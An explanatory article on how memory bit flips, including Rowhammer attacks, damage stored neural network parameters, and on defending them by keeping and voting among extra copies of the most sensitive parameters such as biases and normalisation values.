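# Protecting model parameters from memory faults by storing extra copies in software: how it works and what it costs in storage

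## What does a memory fault do to a stored model?

A neural network computes its output from parameters, which are learned numbers such as weights and biases. Selective replication is a software defence that keeps extra copies of the most sensitive parameters in memory and compares the copies before the model uses them, to detect and repair any that have changed. It guards against bit flips, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1, or a 1 becomes a 0, without any program writing the change. Cosmic rays cause some flips, and attackers cause others deliberately. Researchers have known since 2014 that software can cause flips in a memory chip by reading parts of it very often, a technique called Rowhammer. A bit-flip attack uses such flips to damage or steer a model.

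The most detailed example of the defence is *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge* (Abumandour, 2024), a master's thesis at Simon Fraser University about models on small devices. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger attack on the same weakness. Alaa Alameldeen, who supervised the thesis, is one of the paper's four authors. The paper is mainly about the attack, so the thesis is still the better source on the extra copies, but the paper has newer figures on memory chips and on how current software stores parameters.

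### Parameters in memory

A trained model is stored in a file on disk or flash storage. To run it, a program loads the parameters into main memory, where they stay while the processor fetches them again for each new input. Main memory is nearly always DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), in which each cell holds one bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The cells are arranged in rows, which typically hold 8 KiB each, enough for 8,192 one-byte parameters. Before the processor can read any part of a row, the chip has to copy the whole row into a buffer, which is called activating the row. The capacitors leak charge, so the memory controller also has to refresh every row by rewriting it, usually at least once every 64 milliseconds.

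In Rowhammer, each activation of a memory row slightly disturbs the rows next to it and makes their cells leak charge faster. After enough activations between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row loses so much charge that its bit flips. This is a security problem because a program can flip bits in a row it has no permission to access by repeatedly reading the row next to it.

The number of activations needed to flip a bit is called the Rowhammer threshold, and it has fallen as manufacturers have shrunk the memory cells. In the measurements Abumandour collects, the threshold is 139,000 activations on older DDR3 chips and 10,000 on newer chips of the next generation, DDR4, both used in PCs and servers. It is 4,800 on newer LPDDR4 chips, the low-power kind used in phones and small devices.

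Most cells never flip. Which ones do, and in which direction, depends on the individual chip. Abumandour and colleagues cite a survey of 40 DDR4 modules with Blacksmith, a research tool for testing memory, in which between 0.11 and 2,065 of every million bits flipped, with a median of 33. The median is about two flippable bits per 8 KiB row. An attacker therefore can't pick any bit and flip it, and much of the argument about how dangerous these attacks are depends on that restriction.

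### Why the number format matters

How much harm a flip does depends on what the bit stood for. Training usually produces 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32). One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent and 23 give a fraction, and the value of an ordinary number is

(−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127).

The exponent field of 0.5 holds 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the top bit flips, the field becomes 11111110, or 254, and the parameter becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. In general, flipping this bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, but for a number between 1 and 2 the result is no longer finite.

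Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 can greatly enlarge nearly every parameter in a typical model, because that bit is 0 for any number smaller than 2 in magnitude and learned parameters cluster around zero. In MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, Abumandour found the bit already set to 1 in only 13 of 221,794 parameters. A single parameter that jumps to 10^38 dominates every sum that includes it.

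In a thesis, Abumandour tested six FP32 networks by flipping their bits one at a time, covering every parameter in the smaller networks and a random sample of 100,000 parameters in the larger ones. Abumandour counted a parameter as vulnerable if it had at least one bit whose flip reduced the model's accuracy by 10% in relative terms. The share of vulnerable parameters ranged from 9.6% in MobileNetV1 to 65% in a network that detects faulty machines by their sound.

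A range check can remove most of this vulnerability without extra copies of the parameters. Abumandour's program stores the smallest and largest parameter values of the undamaged model, and whenever a parameter falls outside that range, it resets the top exponent bit to 0. The vulnerable share dropped below 1% in four of the six networks. The highest remaining share was 7.9%, in DS-CNN, a very small network that recognises spoken keywords. The check added an average of 2.46% to running time. The case for copying parameters is therefore weaker for FP32 models than their fragility might suggest, and the thesis uses its copies on models in a different format.

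That format comes from quantisation. An FP32 parameter takes four bytes, and small devices are short of memory and battery, so engineers convert most of the parameters to small integers, usually of 8 bits (INT8). In the common scheme that Abumandour describes, a real value r becomes the integer

q = round(r / S) + Z,

where the scale S is the distance between neighbouring steps and Z is the integer that stands for zero. Z is often simply 0. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1.27. With S = 1.27 / 127 = 0.01, the program stores a weight of 0.05 as the integer 5.

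Computers normally hold signed integers in two's complement. In an eight-bit integer, the top bit counts for −128 and the other seven count for 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. The integer 5 is 00000101. If the top bit flips, it becomes 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, and the weight changes from 0.05 to −1.23. That's a large error for one weight, but some weight in this layer might have had that value anyway, and a single flip can't move an INT8 weight more than 128 steps.

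| Format | Which bit flips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | top exponent bit | 0.5 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| FP32 | lowest fraction bit | 0.5 | about 0.50000006 |
| INT8 | top bit | 5 | −123 |
| INT8 | lowest bit | 5 | 4 |

A quantised model with 8-bit weights still stores its biases in 32 bits. A layer multiplies its weights by the previous layer's outputs and adds up the products. The product of two INT8 numbers can reach 127 × 127 = 16,129, and three products that large overflow a signed 16-bit integer, so the program adds them in a 32-bit accumulator. The bias is a constant that the layer adds to this sum. It has to be on the same scale as the sum, so frameworks store it in 32 bits too. Coarse rounding would also do more harm in a bias than in a weight, because the layer adds the same bias to every output of a channel and the error shifts them all the same way.

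Normalisation parameters, which bring a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, also stay at high precision, because the computation uses reciprocals and square roots, which are sensitive to small numerical errors. Frameworks store biases differently. According to Abumandour and colleagues, TensorFlow Lite, Google's framework for small devices, stores them as 32-bit integers, while PyTorch keeps the biases of its quantised operators in floating point. These high-precision parameters take up little room, but they can hold the wide range of values that quantisation removed from the rest of the model, so a bit flip in one of them can be very damaging.

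### Random flips and searched flips

Random bit flips usually do little harm to a quantised model. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and its accuracy fell by 0.6%. The same paper showed that deliberately chosen flips can ruin a quantised model, although for some time people took results like the first to mean that such models were fairly safe. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million cut ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 classes of image, from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as blind guessing.

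Their method, progressive bit search, works in rounds. The search program first calculates how steeply the model's loss (its measure of error) would rise with a change in each bit, and picks the bit with the steepest rise in each layer. It flips these candidates one layer at a time, recording the loss and undoing each flip. Then it makes the most harmful flip permanent and starts the next round from the damaged model. The number of flips needed depends partly on which images the search happens to use. On CIFAR-10, an easier test with ten classes, bringing accuracy below 11% took between 7 and 17 flips in five trials on the small ResNet-20, and between 8 and 31 in five trials on the somewhat deeper ResNet-32.

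Rakin and colleagues simulated these flips, relying on earlier work for the claim that Rowhammer can flip a single bit at any address. That claim looks optimistic in light of the survey of DDR4 modules, because on the median module any given position in memory has roughly a 1 in 30,000 chance of holding a flippable cell. Flipping thirteen specific bits would therefore be hard, but it isn't out of reach, since a later attack called DeepHammer applied the search to real Rowhammer flips by restricting it to bits that the hardware could flip.

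Thirteen flips chosen by a search do damage that 100 random flips don't, so a useful test of a defence has to place the flips where they do damage. If a quantised model survives random flips spread over all its bits, the defence may not be the reason, because the undefended model would probably have survived too. A defence that copies only a few parameters also leaves most of the INT8 weights as exposed to a search as they were before.

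### What the attacker knows

Progressive bit search needs the model's structure, every parameter value and a batch of inputs. An attacker who knows the structure and all the values is called a white-box attacker. Rakin and colleagues assumed an attacker of this kind who has no access to the training data or the details of training. A semi-black-box attacker knows the structure but not the values. Abumandour's thesis assumes a semi-black-box attacker who can cause bit flips in the model's memory, either by running software on the victim's device or by reaching it over a network, but can't interfere with training.

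Abumandour and colleagues argue that someone could realistically know a model's structure without knowing its parameter values. Companies often take a published model and train it further on their own data, so the structure is public but the values are private. For proprietary models, other researchers have recovered the structure from outside. Abumandour and colleagues add that some operators keep training a model while it is in service, so even stolen values go out of date.

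Researchers have also estimated parameter values from outside, by measuring a device's power use or timing. According to the thesis, small models barely affect a device's total power draw, which makes them harder to read this way, and the other methods exploit particular hardware. That argument seems reasonable for small devices, but it doesn't necessarily apply to a large model on a shared server.

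An adaptive attacker knows the defence and plans around it. Knowing the defence is separate from knowing the model, so an adaptive attacker can be white-box or semi-black-box. If the defence stores extra copies of the parameters, such an attacker would target the copies too. Testing a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it is an easy test.

All of these attackers can flip only a limited number of bits before the model is reloaded. A single flip in the right region can take a long time to produce, and flips exist only in DRAM, so the correct values come back when the system restarts or the program reloads the model from disk. Abumandour treats both facts as limits on the attacker, who must do the damage with few flips and before the next reload. A defence therefore has to withstand only as much corruption as an attacker can cause between two reloads. An attacker has more time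 on a device that runs for months without a restart than on one that restarts every night, so no fixed number of flips is right for every test.

### Rowhammer on DDR4 and DDR5

To prevent Rowhammer bit flips, manufacturers build Target Row Refresh (TRR) into most DDR4 modules. TRR counts activations for a small number of rows and refreshes the neighbours of any row that seems to be activated too often. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, a 2025 account of the company's work with outside researchers, lists several attacks that bypassed TRR, including TRRespass, Half-Double and Blacksmith. It is more or less settled that flips are possible on DDR4 and that their number varies enormously from module to module.

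For a while, DDR5 seemed more resistant to bit flips. Researchers tried an attack called ZenHammer on ten DDR5 devices in 2024, and nine showed no flips, SecurityWeek reported. The threshold for flips was also hard to measure, because no general tool could switch off DDR5's refreshing. Gloor, Jattke and Razavi, in *REFault*, built a device to do this by altering commands on their way to the memory.

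In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how TRR operates in DDR5 chips and caused flips on all 15 of the modules they tried. On a production PC with default settings, they used the flips to gain full control of the machine in as little as 109 seconds. The error correction inside DDR5 chips did not prevent the attack, according to the ETH Zurich team quoted by The Hacker News in *RowHammer Attack* (2025). The result shows that DDR5 is not immune, but the tests were narrow. All the modules came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix, and the team used a single AMD platform, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*. The team also targeted the operating system, not a neural network.

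Marazzi and colleagues consider a principled fix for Rowhammer, such as a separate activation counter for every row, mandatory for future devices, and the industry has approved a standard for such counters. According to Google, DDR5 systems in use in 2025 lacked them, and existing protections make attacks harder "but not impossible". Modules already in use can't gain the counters because the memory itself must support them. The DDR5 standard already includes a less thorough mechanism, refresh management, but Sims reported in 2026, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, that processors had apparently not yet implemented it. Graphics cards are also vulnerable, with flip rates that now approach those on DDR4, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*.

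In October 2026, Antipov's *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* described new firmware that makes a more cautious refresh mode the default on existing PCs with AMD Ryzen processors. The article doesn't give a measurement of how much this slows them. It mentions that the Phoenix researchers lost 8.4% of performance when they tripled the refresh rate, but that is a different mechanism. Users can switch the new mode off, and some will want to because it can make hand-tuned memory unstable.

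Antipov also notes that nobody has confirmed a Rowhammer attack in a real incident, and Sims says much the same. The evidence for the threat comes from laboratories. Abumandour still wants a software defence because the stronger hardware proposals require changes to the chips and slow the memory down more as thresholds fall, so they suit large systems better than the small devices the thesis is meant to protect.

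## Which parameters are worth copying?

Two extra copies of every parameter would triple the size of a model, and small devices rarely have that much spare memory. Copying only some parameters is worthwhile only if flips in a small share of the stored bits can cause most of the damage. That isn't true of every model. In the FP32 network that detects faulty machines by their sound, Abumandour found 65% of the parameters vulnerable, so two extra copies of each would add 130% to the model's size. Quantised models suit the method better, because most random bit flips have almost no effect on them.

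To find the bits that are harmful when flipped, researchers have looked at data types, scores for individual weights, and the position of each bit within its number. The results depend on whether the flips are random or chosen by an attacker, so a list of bits to protect that works against one kind of flip can fail against the other.

### High-precision regions

To find the weak spots of quantised models, Abumandour took three small INT8 models, DS-CNN, MobileNetV1 and AutoEncoder (the machine-sound network), and treated each as one long row of bits, flipping every bit in turn and measuring the accuracy after each flip. Most single flips made little difference, but in a few short, unbroken stretches, one flip could push accuracy below random guessing. These stretches were the vectors of high-precision parameters.

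Abumandour then flipped random bits within those vectors until the model was only guessing, and repeated this 500 times for each of six models.

| Model | Accuracy before the flips | Median flips to guessing |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 80.0% | 7 |
| DS-CNN | 90.2% | 10 |
| DenseNet121 | 84.0% | 14 |
| AutoEncoder | 81.0% | 16 |
| MobileNetV1 | 84.2% | 32 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.5% | not reached |

The thesis gives two figures for the number of flips that reduce DenseNet121 to guessing, 14 in the results and abstract and 10 in the introduction and conclusion. Either is a tiny fraction of the model's more than 58 million bits. No practical number of flips reduced ResNet-50 to guessing, but a median of 21 cut its accuracy by 10% in relative terms. Random flips spread over a whole model did much less damage. Even 50 had little effect on most of the models, although DS-CNN started to fail at around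 40.

Abumandour and colleagues have since found the same weakness with fewer flips. They tested six convolutional networks, which slide small filters called kernels across their input, and assumed that every bit they chose would flip. On each network, at least 89.8% of 1,000 runs reached chance accuracy (the accuracy of always guessing the most common class) within 32 flips. ResNet-50 now reached chance accuracy too, with a median of 14 flips in the successful runs. For ResNet-8, ResNet-18, DS-CNN and DenseNet121, the median was between 2 and 4. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap between the two studies, since ResNet-50 started at 96.1% accuracy in the paper and 84.5% in the thesis. The lower counts are the safer assumption when planning a defence.

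A bias can do this much damage because a quantised layer stores it as a 32-bit integer multiple of a very small scale s. Flipping bit k (counting from 0) changes the bias by s × 2^k, whatever its value was. Suppose s is 0.0005 and the layer's 8-bit outputs can represent values from −6.4 to 6.35. Flipping bit 4 changes the bias by 0.008, which is less than one output step. Flipping bit 15 changes it by 16.4, which is more than the whole output range, so every output of that channel ends up at the same limit for every input. In this example, flipping any of the 17 bits from 15 to 31 has this effect, so an attacker doesn't need to know exactly which bit to hit.

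To compare data types directly, Abumandour and colleagues also flipped one random bit in a tensor (an array of parameters), recorded how far the model's raw class scores moved, and averaged the squared change over 200 trials. The average for the median bias tensor was 65 to 12,000 times as large as for the median 8-bit tensor, depending on the network. In ResNet-18, a typical flip in a high-precision parameter altered 54% of the intermediate values by more than 10% and lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points. A typical flip in an 8-bit weight altered 1% of the values and did not lower accuracy.

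A defender can easily choose parameters by data type, because the 32-bit tensors can be listed from the model's structure without test data, gradients or trial bit flips. In the thesis, these tensors never made up more than about 4% of the model. The attack in the newer paper first targets small tensors and those that several operations read, because corruption in a shared tensor reaches all of those operations. A defender who is short of memory could copy the tensors in the same order.

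### What a list of 32-bit tensors leaves out

A stored model contains more than weights and biases. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei looked for single points of failure, bits that can cause a crash, a freeze or a severe loss of accuracy when they flip alone. They compiled a small network that recognises handwritten digits for an AMD-Xilinx accelerator chip, flipped each of the compiled file's roughly 47,000 bits one at a time, and ran every damaged version on the chip. A second computer reset the chip when it froze.

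About 64% of the flips left accuracy unchanged and 15% reduced it slightly. Another 4.5% cut it by a fifth or more, 8.7% made the application fail and 8.1% froze the system. These last three outcomes make about one bit in five a single point of failure, but hardly any of these bits were in the parameters. In the region for weights and biases, 0.33% of the bits were single points of failure, compared with 22% to 35% in the code for the three layers. When Gongye and Fei saved the same network in TorchScript, PyTorch's format for deployed models, 40% of the flips stopped the program from running and very few lowered its accuracy.

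These figures don't apply directly to Rowhammer. Gongye and Fei damaged the file before the program loaded it, and some failures came from corrupted layer names, which a program probably doesn't need once the model is in memory. Damaged code is dangerous at any time, but copying parameters doesn't protect the code.

Gongye and Fei's result on scaling factors matters more for choosing what to copy. The program divides each layer's 32-bit sums by a scaling factor to bring them back to eight bits. In one example, a flip in the top bit changed a factor from 134 to 6. Most of the layer's outputs then fell outside the 8-bit range, and the program clipped them to the range's minimum or maximum. Gongye and Fei flipped the top bit of one layer's factor at a time in ResNet-18, and more than half of these flips reduced the model to random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In ResNet-50, 35% of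 the flips had this effect.

The scaling factors in that test were 8-bit integers, so a rule that copies only 32-bit values would miss them. On the AMD-Xilinx chip they were embedded in the layers' instructions, where a program that copies parameter tensors wouldn't find them. Abumandour names biases and normalisation parameters as the values to copy, but not scaling factors. A model has few scaling factors, so a defender who can reach them should probably copy them too.

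The evidence on biases is more mixed. On the accelerator, flips in the top two bits of the ten output-layer biases reduced accuracy from 93% to as low as 46%, but similar flips did less harm in TorchScript. These biases appear to have been 8-bit values, which would limit the damage.

### Scoring individual weights

To choose among the 8-bit weights, which a list of high-precision parameters leaves out, a defender needs a score for each weight.

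The simplest score is the weight's absolute value. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, use it in an attack called Deep Neural Lesion, which reverses the signs of large weights. A defender can use the same ranking to decide what to copy. The justification comes from research on pruning, the practice of deleting weights that a network can do without. If a weight changes by Δw, the loss changes by approximately

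g Δw + ½ H (Δw)²,

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and H is the curvature. In a fully trained model the slope is close to zero, so the first term drops out. Flipping the sign turns w into −w, so Δw = −2w and the loss rises by about

½ H (2w)² = 2w²H.

If the curvature is similar throughout a layer, reversing the largest weights does the most damage. Reversing a weight of 0.5 raises the loss 100 times as much as reversing a weight of 0.05. The formula ignores interactions between weights and is an approximation for small changes, but reversing a large weight is a large change. The formula is therefore more useful for justifying the ranking than for predicting the damage.

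Scores of this kind do identify important weights. Galil and colleagues tested 48 ImageNet classifiers and found that, in many of them, even 100,000 random sign flips didn't consistently reduce accuracy. Ten chosen flips reduced accuracy by more than 60% in 43 of the 48 models.

The attack chose which weights to flip by position as well as size. In ShuffleNetV2, a small image classifier, the largest weights are in the later layers, and flipping the signs of the five largest lowered accuracy by only 0.39%. A single flip chosen from the first ten layers lowered it by 93.9%. An error in an early layer passes through all the layers after it, so the attack considers only the first ten. It also takes at most one weight from each kernel, because two sign flips in the same kernel can partly cancel out. A defender has no reason to protect only one weight per kernel, since an attacker who finds the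 largest one protected could flip the next largest.

Preferring early layers doesn't always work either. In the language model Qwen3-4B, 30 flips chosen by magnitude from the first five blocks of layers lowered accuracy by 2.3%, while 14 chosen from all the layers reduced it to zero.

A refined version of the score adds a measure of how strongly the model's outputs respond to each weight:

|w| + |g w + ½ g² w²|.

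Here g is the slope of the sum of the outputs on a single random input, and g² replaces the curvature, which takes a lot of computation. Calculating the score takes one forward and one backward pass through the network and needs no real data. On an INT8 version of ResNet-50, one flip chosen by the refined score removed 99.4% of the accuracy, while the attack that ranks by magnitude needed eight flips to remove 99.7%.

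The argument for ranking by magnitude is weaker for INT8 weights, because it assumes that a flip turns w into −w. Flipping the top bit of an INT8 weight changes it by 128S, whatever its value, where S is the layer's scale. The same formula then gives ½H(128S)², which doesn't depend on w. Within a layer, the effect of this flip should therefore depend on the curvature H, not the size of the weight. Size may still be a useful guide between layers, because S is larger in layers whose largest weights are larger. This may partly explain why ranking by magnitude still works on INT8 models.

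Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, score weights by their contribution to the output instead. Triple modular redundancy (TMR) means keeping three replicas of a value and using the value on which at least two of them agree. To decide which weights get the extra replicas, Soroush and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's decisions. The calculation starts from the output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that feed it:

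R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j.

R_j is the score of neuron j, z_ij is the contribution it receives from neuron i (the activation of i multiplied by the weight between them), and z_j is the sum of all the contributions. If three neurons contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a neuron with a score of 20, they receive scores of 12, 6 and 2 from it. The rule varies slightly with the type of layer. In fully connected layers, for example, it adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. Soroush and colleagues rank the weights by these scores and copy the top 1%.

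One experiment compared choosing weights by relevance, by magnitude and at random in AlexNet, an older image classifier, using handwritten digits. Bit flips in the most relevant weights did the most damage, followed by flips in the largest weights and then flips in random weights. With 1% of the weights copied, injected faults reduced accuracy by at most 2% when the copied weights were chosen by relevance, but lowered it to below 30% when they were chosen by magnitude. Choosing by relevance also worked better on VGG16, another image classifier.

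The gap is large, but the test favours relevance. The published algorithm flips bits only in the weights the method selected, and it always flips bit 29 of the 32-bit number, the second-highest exponent bit. That bit is 1 in almost any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, and flipping it to 0 divides the weight by 2^64, making it practically zero. The test therefore mostly measures the effect of removing the most relevant weights, which is close to the definition of relevance. It is poor evidence about flips that make an unimportant weight enormous, which are the most dangerous flips in an FP32 model.

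Soroush and colleagues also criticise other methods for depending on data. But their own formula includes the neurons' activations, so its scores depend to some extent on the inputs the defender uses.

### Bits within a weight

Research on radiation produced an early comparison of bit positions. In *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks*, Yan, Shi and colleagues (2019) flipped the sign bit, the top exponent bit and the top fraction bit of each parameter in ResNet-56, an FP32 image classifier, one bit at a time. They recorded the worst loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for each part of the network.

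| Bit | First layer | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 28.09 | 6.43 | 2.08 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Top exponent | 70.19 | 70.19 | 70.19 | 70.19 | 70.19 |
| Top fraction | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A flip in the top exponent bit, anywhere in the network, reduced the model's accuracy to chance among 100 classes. This is mostly because an exponent flip can change a parameter far more than a sign flip, which changes it by twice its size, or a fraction flip, which changes it by at most half its size.

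The sign-bit figures also support favoring early layers. Yan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the network's activation function, which sets negative values to zero and can erase an error before it reaches the output. An error from an early layer spreads over more values along the way, so the function is less likely to erase all of it.

Sign-bit flips are a poor guide to the worst damage a memory fault can do to a language model. Galil and colleagues reduced three language models to 0% accuracy by flipping a single chosen exponent bit in each, and one random exponent flip left Qwen3-30B-A3B with 6% accuracy.

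Earlier work on a defence called RADAR, cited by Abumandour and colleagues, found that searches for harmful bit flips in INT8 weights almost always pick the top bit. Every weight has a top bit, so the difficulty is choosing which weights to protect. Storing two extra copies of just the top bit of every weight would still add 25% to the stored weights.

Combining the two kinds of ranking takes less storage. Galil and colleagues suggest copying only the sign bits of the highest-scoring weights. Soroush and colleagues prefer to copy whole weights, because copying only the sign bits leaves the other bits exposed. The risk from isolated flips in fraction bits looks small, since the worst case in ResNet-56 was less than half a percentage point. Copying the whole value makes sense for a 32-bit bias, because so many of its bits are harmful when flipped.

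### Matching the list to the attack

The methods differ in what they require from the defender and in what they can overlook.

| Way of choosing | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit data type | the model's structure | scaling factors kept elsewhere; harmful sets of INT8 weights |
| Flipping every bit | labelled test data and a full test for each bit | damage that takes several flips together |
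| Magnitude | the parameter values | small weights in sensitive places |
| One-pass score | the values, plus one forward and one backward pass | interactions between weights |
| Relevance | the values and some inputs | weights that do harm only when a flip enlarges them |
| Bit position | the number format | differences between weights and layers |

Flipping each bit in turn gives the most direct evidence of which parameters are worth copying, but it is practical only for small models. With 1,000 test images per flip, DenseNet121's 58 million bits would take 58 billion runs of the model. Because this method tests each flip alone, it would also make nearly all INT8 weights look harmless, even though a few well-chosen flips together can ruin the model.

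Copying the high-precision parameters removes most of the risk from an attacker who doesn't know the parameter values. The remaining threat is random flips in the 8-bit weights. When Abumandour and colleagues spread up to 64 random flips over all the parameter bits, including the high-precision ones, median accuracy barely changed in five of their six convolutional networks. In the sixth, DS-CNN, a third of the runs fell to chance accuracy. DS-CNN keeps 9.7% of its parameter bits in 32-bit tensors, a larger share than the other networks, so random flips hit those tensors more often.

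An attacker who knows the values can also search the 8-bit weights for the most damaging bits to flip. Again assuming that every chosen bit flips, progressive bit search took 6 to 19 flips to reduce ResNet-8, ResNet-18, DenseNet121 and DS-CNN to chance accuracy. Random flips in the high-precision parameters took a median of only 2 to 4. A defender should therefore copy the high-precision parameters first, whether or not the attacker knows the values, but this doesn't protect the 8-bit weights from a searched attack.

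Abumandour accepts this limit and suggests, without testing it, that defenders run the search themselves before deployment and protect the bits it finds. But a search finds one harmful set of bits, and there may be many others. Galil and colleagues tested a broader list by protecting the 1% of weights they ranked highest. Progressive bit search then did almost no harm to ResNet-18, ResNet-50 or a vision transformer. MobileNetV2 still lost 44% of its accuracy, although the paper describes the attack as nullified on every model.

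A list of individual weights can also go out of date. When Abumandour and colleagues trained their networks for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data), up to 40.1% of the 8-bit weights changed. A defender who ranks weights would have to score them again after such an update. A defender who copies the high-precision parameters only has to refresh the copies, because those parameters stay in the same tensors.

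## How does voting among copies repair a flipped bit?

A program needs three replicas of a parameter to correct a flip, though two are enough to detect one. Suppose it stores a bias of 1,200 in two places and later reads back 1,200 and 1,073,743,024. One of the values has changed, but the comparison doesn't show which. If a third replica still holds 1,200, the program can use the value that two replicas share.

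A program with only two replicas needs a way other than voting to find the right value. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (Flad, Leyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that uses parity, an extra check bit, to find the damaged replica and then overwrites it with the good one. NASA describes computers with paired memories. When the memory in use produced an error, the computer switched to the other one, and it failed only if both had errors at the same location.

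With three replicas of each sensitive parameter, a program can repair a flipped value from memory and continue running. It could instead keep two replicas and reload the model file from disk whenever they differ. That saves a copy, but the model has to wait for the reload, and an attacker who keeps causing flips could keep it waiting.

### From circuits to stored data

Majority voting began as a way to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) treated error as a normal part of how a machine works. One of his building blocks was the "majority organ", a component whose output matches the majority of its inputs.

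Ten years later, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out when voting helps, with space and military computers in mind. Three identical modules do the same job and a voting circuit passes on the majority result. If each module works with probability R, the modules fail independently and the voting circuit never fails, the trio works with probability

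R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

The first term covers the case where all three modules work, and the second covers the three ways exactly one can fail. If each module works 90% of the time, the trio works 97.2% of the time. If R is below one half, the trio is less reliable than a single module.

Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore recommended voting on small parts. They considered a computer with a 37% chance of completing its mission without a failure. By their formula, tripling the whole computer would reduce that chance to 31%, while splitting it into 60 modules, and tripling and voting on each, would raise the chance to 95%. The size of the unit being voted on matters in the same way for stored parameters.

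Researchers later used voting in software to help programs survive programming errors. *DieHard* (Berger and Zorn, 2006) runs several instances of a whole program at once, each with a differently randomised memory layout, and votes on their output. *Samurai* (Pattabiraman, Grover and Zorn, 2006; Pattabiraman et al., EuroSys 2008) protects only the data that the programmer marks as critical. It uses replicas and error correction, and provides special operations for reading and updating that data. Selective replication of a model's parameters follows the same plan, but guards against memory faults instead of bugs in C or C++ programs.

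### The vote, step by step

To protect quantised models, Abumandour modified TensorFlow Lite Micro, a version of TensorFlow Lite for very small devices. The modified program stores two extra copies of every high-precision tensor. During inference, when the model processes an input, the program

1. fetches all three replicas of the parameter,
2. takes a majority vote,
3. uses the winning value in the computation, and
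4. overwrites any replica that disagrees with the winner.

In binary, 1,200 is 10010110000, or 1,024 + 128 + 32 + 16. Bit 30 is 0 and is worth 2^30 = 1,073,741,824 when set, so flipping it changes the value to 1,073,743,024. The table shows the three replicas of this bias through one flip and one vote.

| | Replica A | Replica B | Replica C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After loading | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
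| After bit 30 flips in B | 1,200 | 1,073,743,024 | 1,200 |
| After the vote and repair | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

With the scale of 0.0005 from the earlier example, the layer adds a bias of 0.6 after the vote, instead of about 537,000.

The program already has the right value for the current input, so overwriting the damaged replica only protects later inputs. If B kept its flipped bit, one more flip of bit 30, in either A or C, would make the wrong value win. After a repair, the wrong value can win only if two replicas go wrong before the next vote.

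Suppose flips arrive at random and each bit in the three copies has a small chance p of flipping between votes. If each vote repairs the flipped copies, the chance that the majority is wrong for a given bit in at least one of n votes is about 3np². Without repair, flips accumulate until each copy of the bit has about an np chance of being wrong, and the chance of a wrong majority rises to about 3n²p². Over 100 votes, repair therefore makes a failure about 100 times less likely. The benefit is less certain against Rowhammer, because rewriting a bit doesn't strengthen the weak memory cell that stores it, and an attacker can flip the same cell again.

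The program also has to write every legitimate change to all three replicas. If a model continues training while in service and a new bias reaches only one replica, the next vote will restore the old value, as if the update were a fault. Samurai's update operation writes changes to all the replicas for ordinary programs, and a model that keeps learning would need an equivalent.

### Voting on bits or on whole values

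A program can vote separately on each bit position or compare the stored values as wholes. The bitwise vote is

winner = (A AND B) OR (B AND C) OR (A AND C),

where each operation works on all 32 bits at once. The result has a 1 wherever at least two replicas have a 1. In a whole-value vote, the program looks for two replicas that match in every bit.

The two methods give the same answer when only one replica has changed, however many of its bits are wrong, but they can differ when two or three have changed. In the table, flipping bit 20 adds 1,048,576, and flipping bit 10, which is 1 in the number 1,200, subtracts 1,024.

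| Flipped bits | A | B | C | Bitwise vote | Whole-value vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in B | 1,200 | 1,073,743,024 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 20 in A, 30 in B | 1,049,776 | 1,073,743,024 | 1,200 | 1,200 | no majority |
| 20 in A, 30 in B, 10 in C | 1,049,776 | 1,073,743,024 | 176 | 1,200 | no majority |
| 30 in A and B | 1,073,743,024 | 1,073,743,024 | 1,200 | 1,073,743,024 | 1,073,743,024 |
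| 30 in A and B, 20 in A | 1,074,791,600 | 1,073,743,024 | 1,200 | 1,073,743,024 | no majority |

When all three replicas are damaged in different places, the bitwise vote still recovers 1,200, even though no replica still holds that value. When the same bit has flipped in two replicas, both methods pick the wrong value, and the repair step then overwrites the one good replica with it. In the last row, the whole-value vote at least detects the error, while the bitwise vote returns a wrong number without warning.

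A whole-value vote needs a rule for when all three copies differ. Reloading the parameter from disk is safer than choosing one of the copies. A program that uses A if A equals B and otherwise uses C gives the right answer after any single flip, but if A and C have different errors, it uses C even though B is correct.

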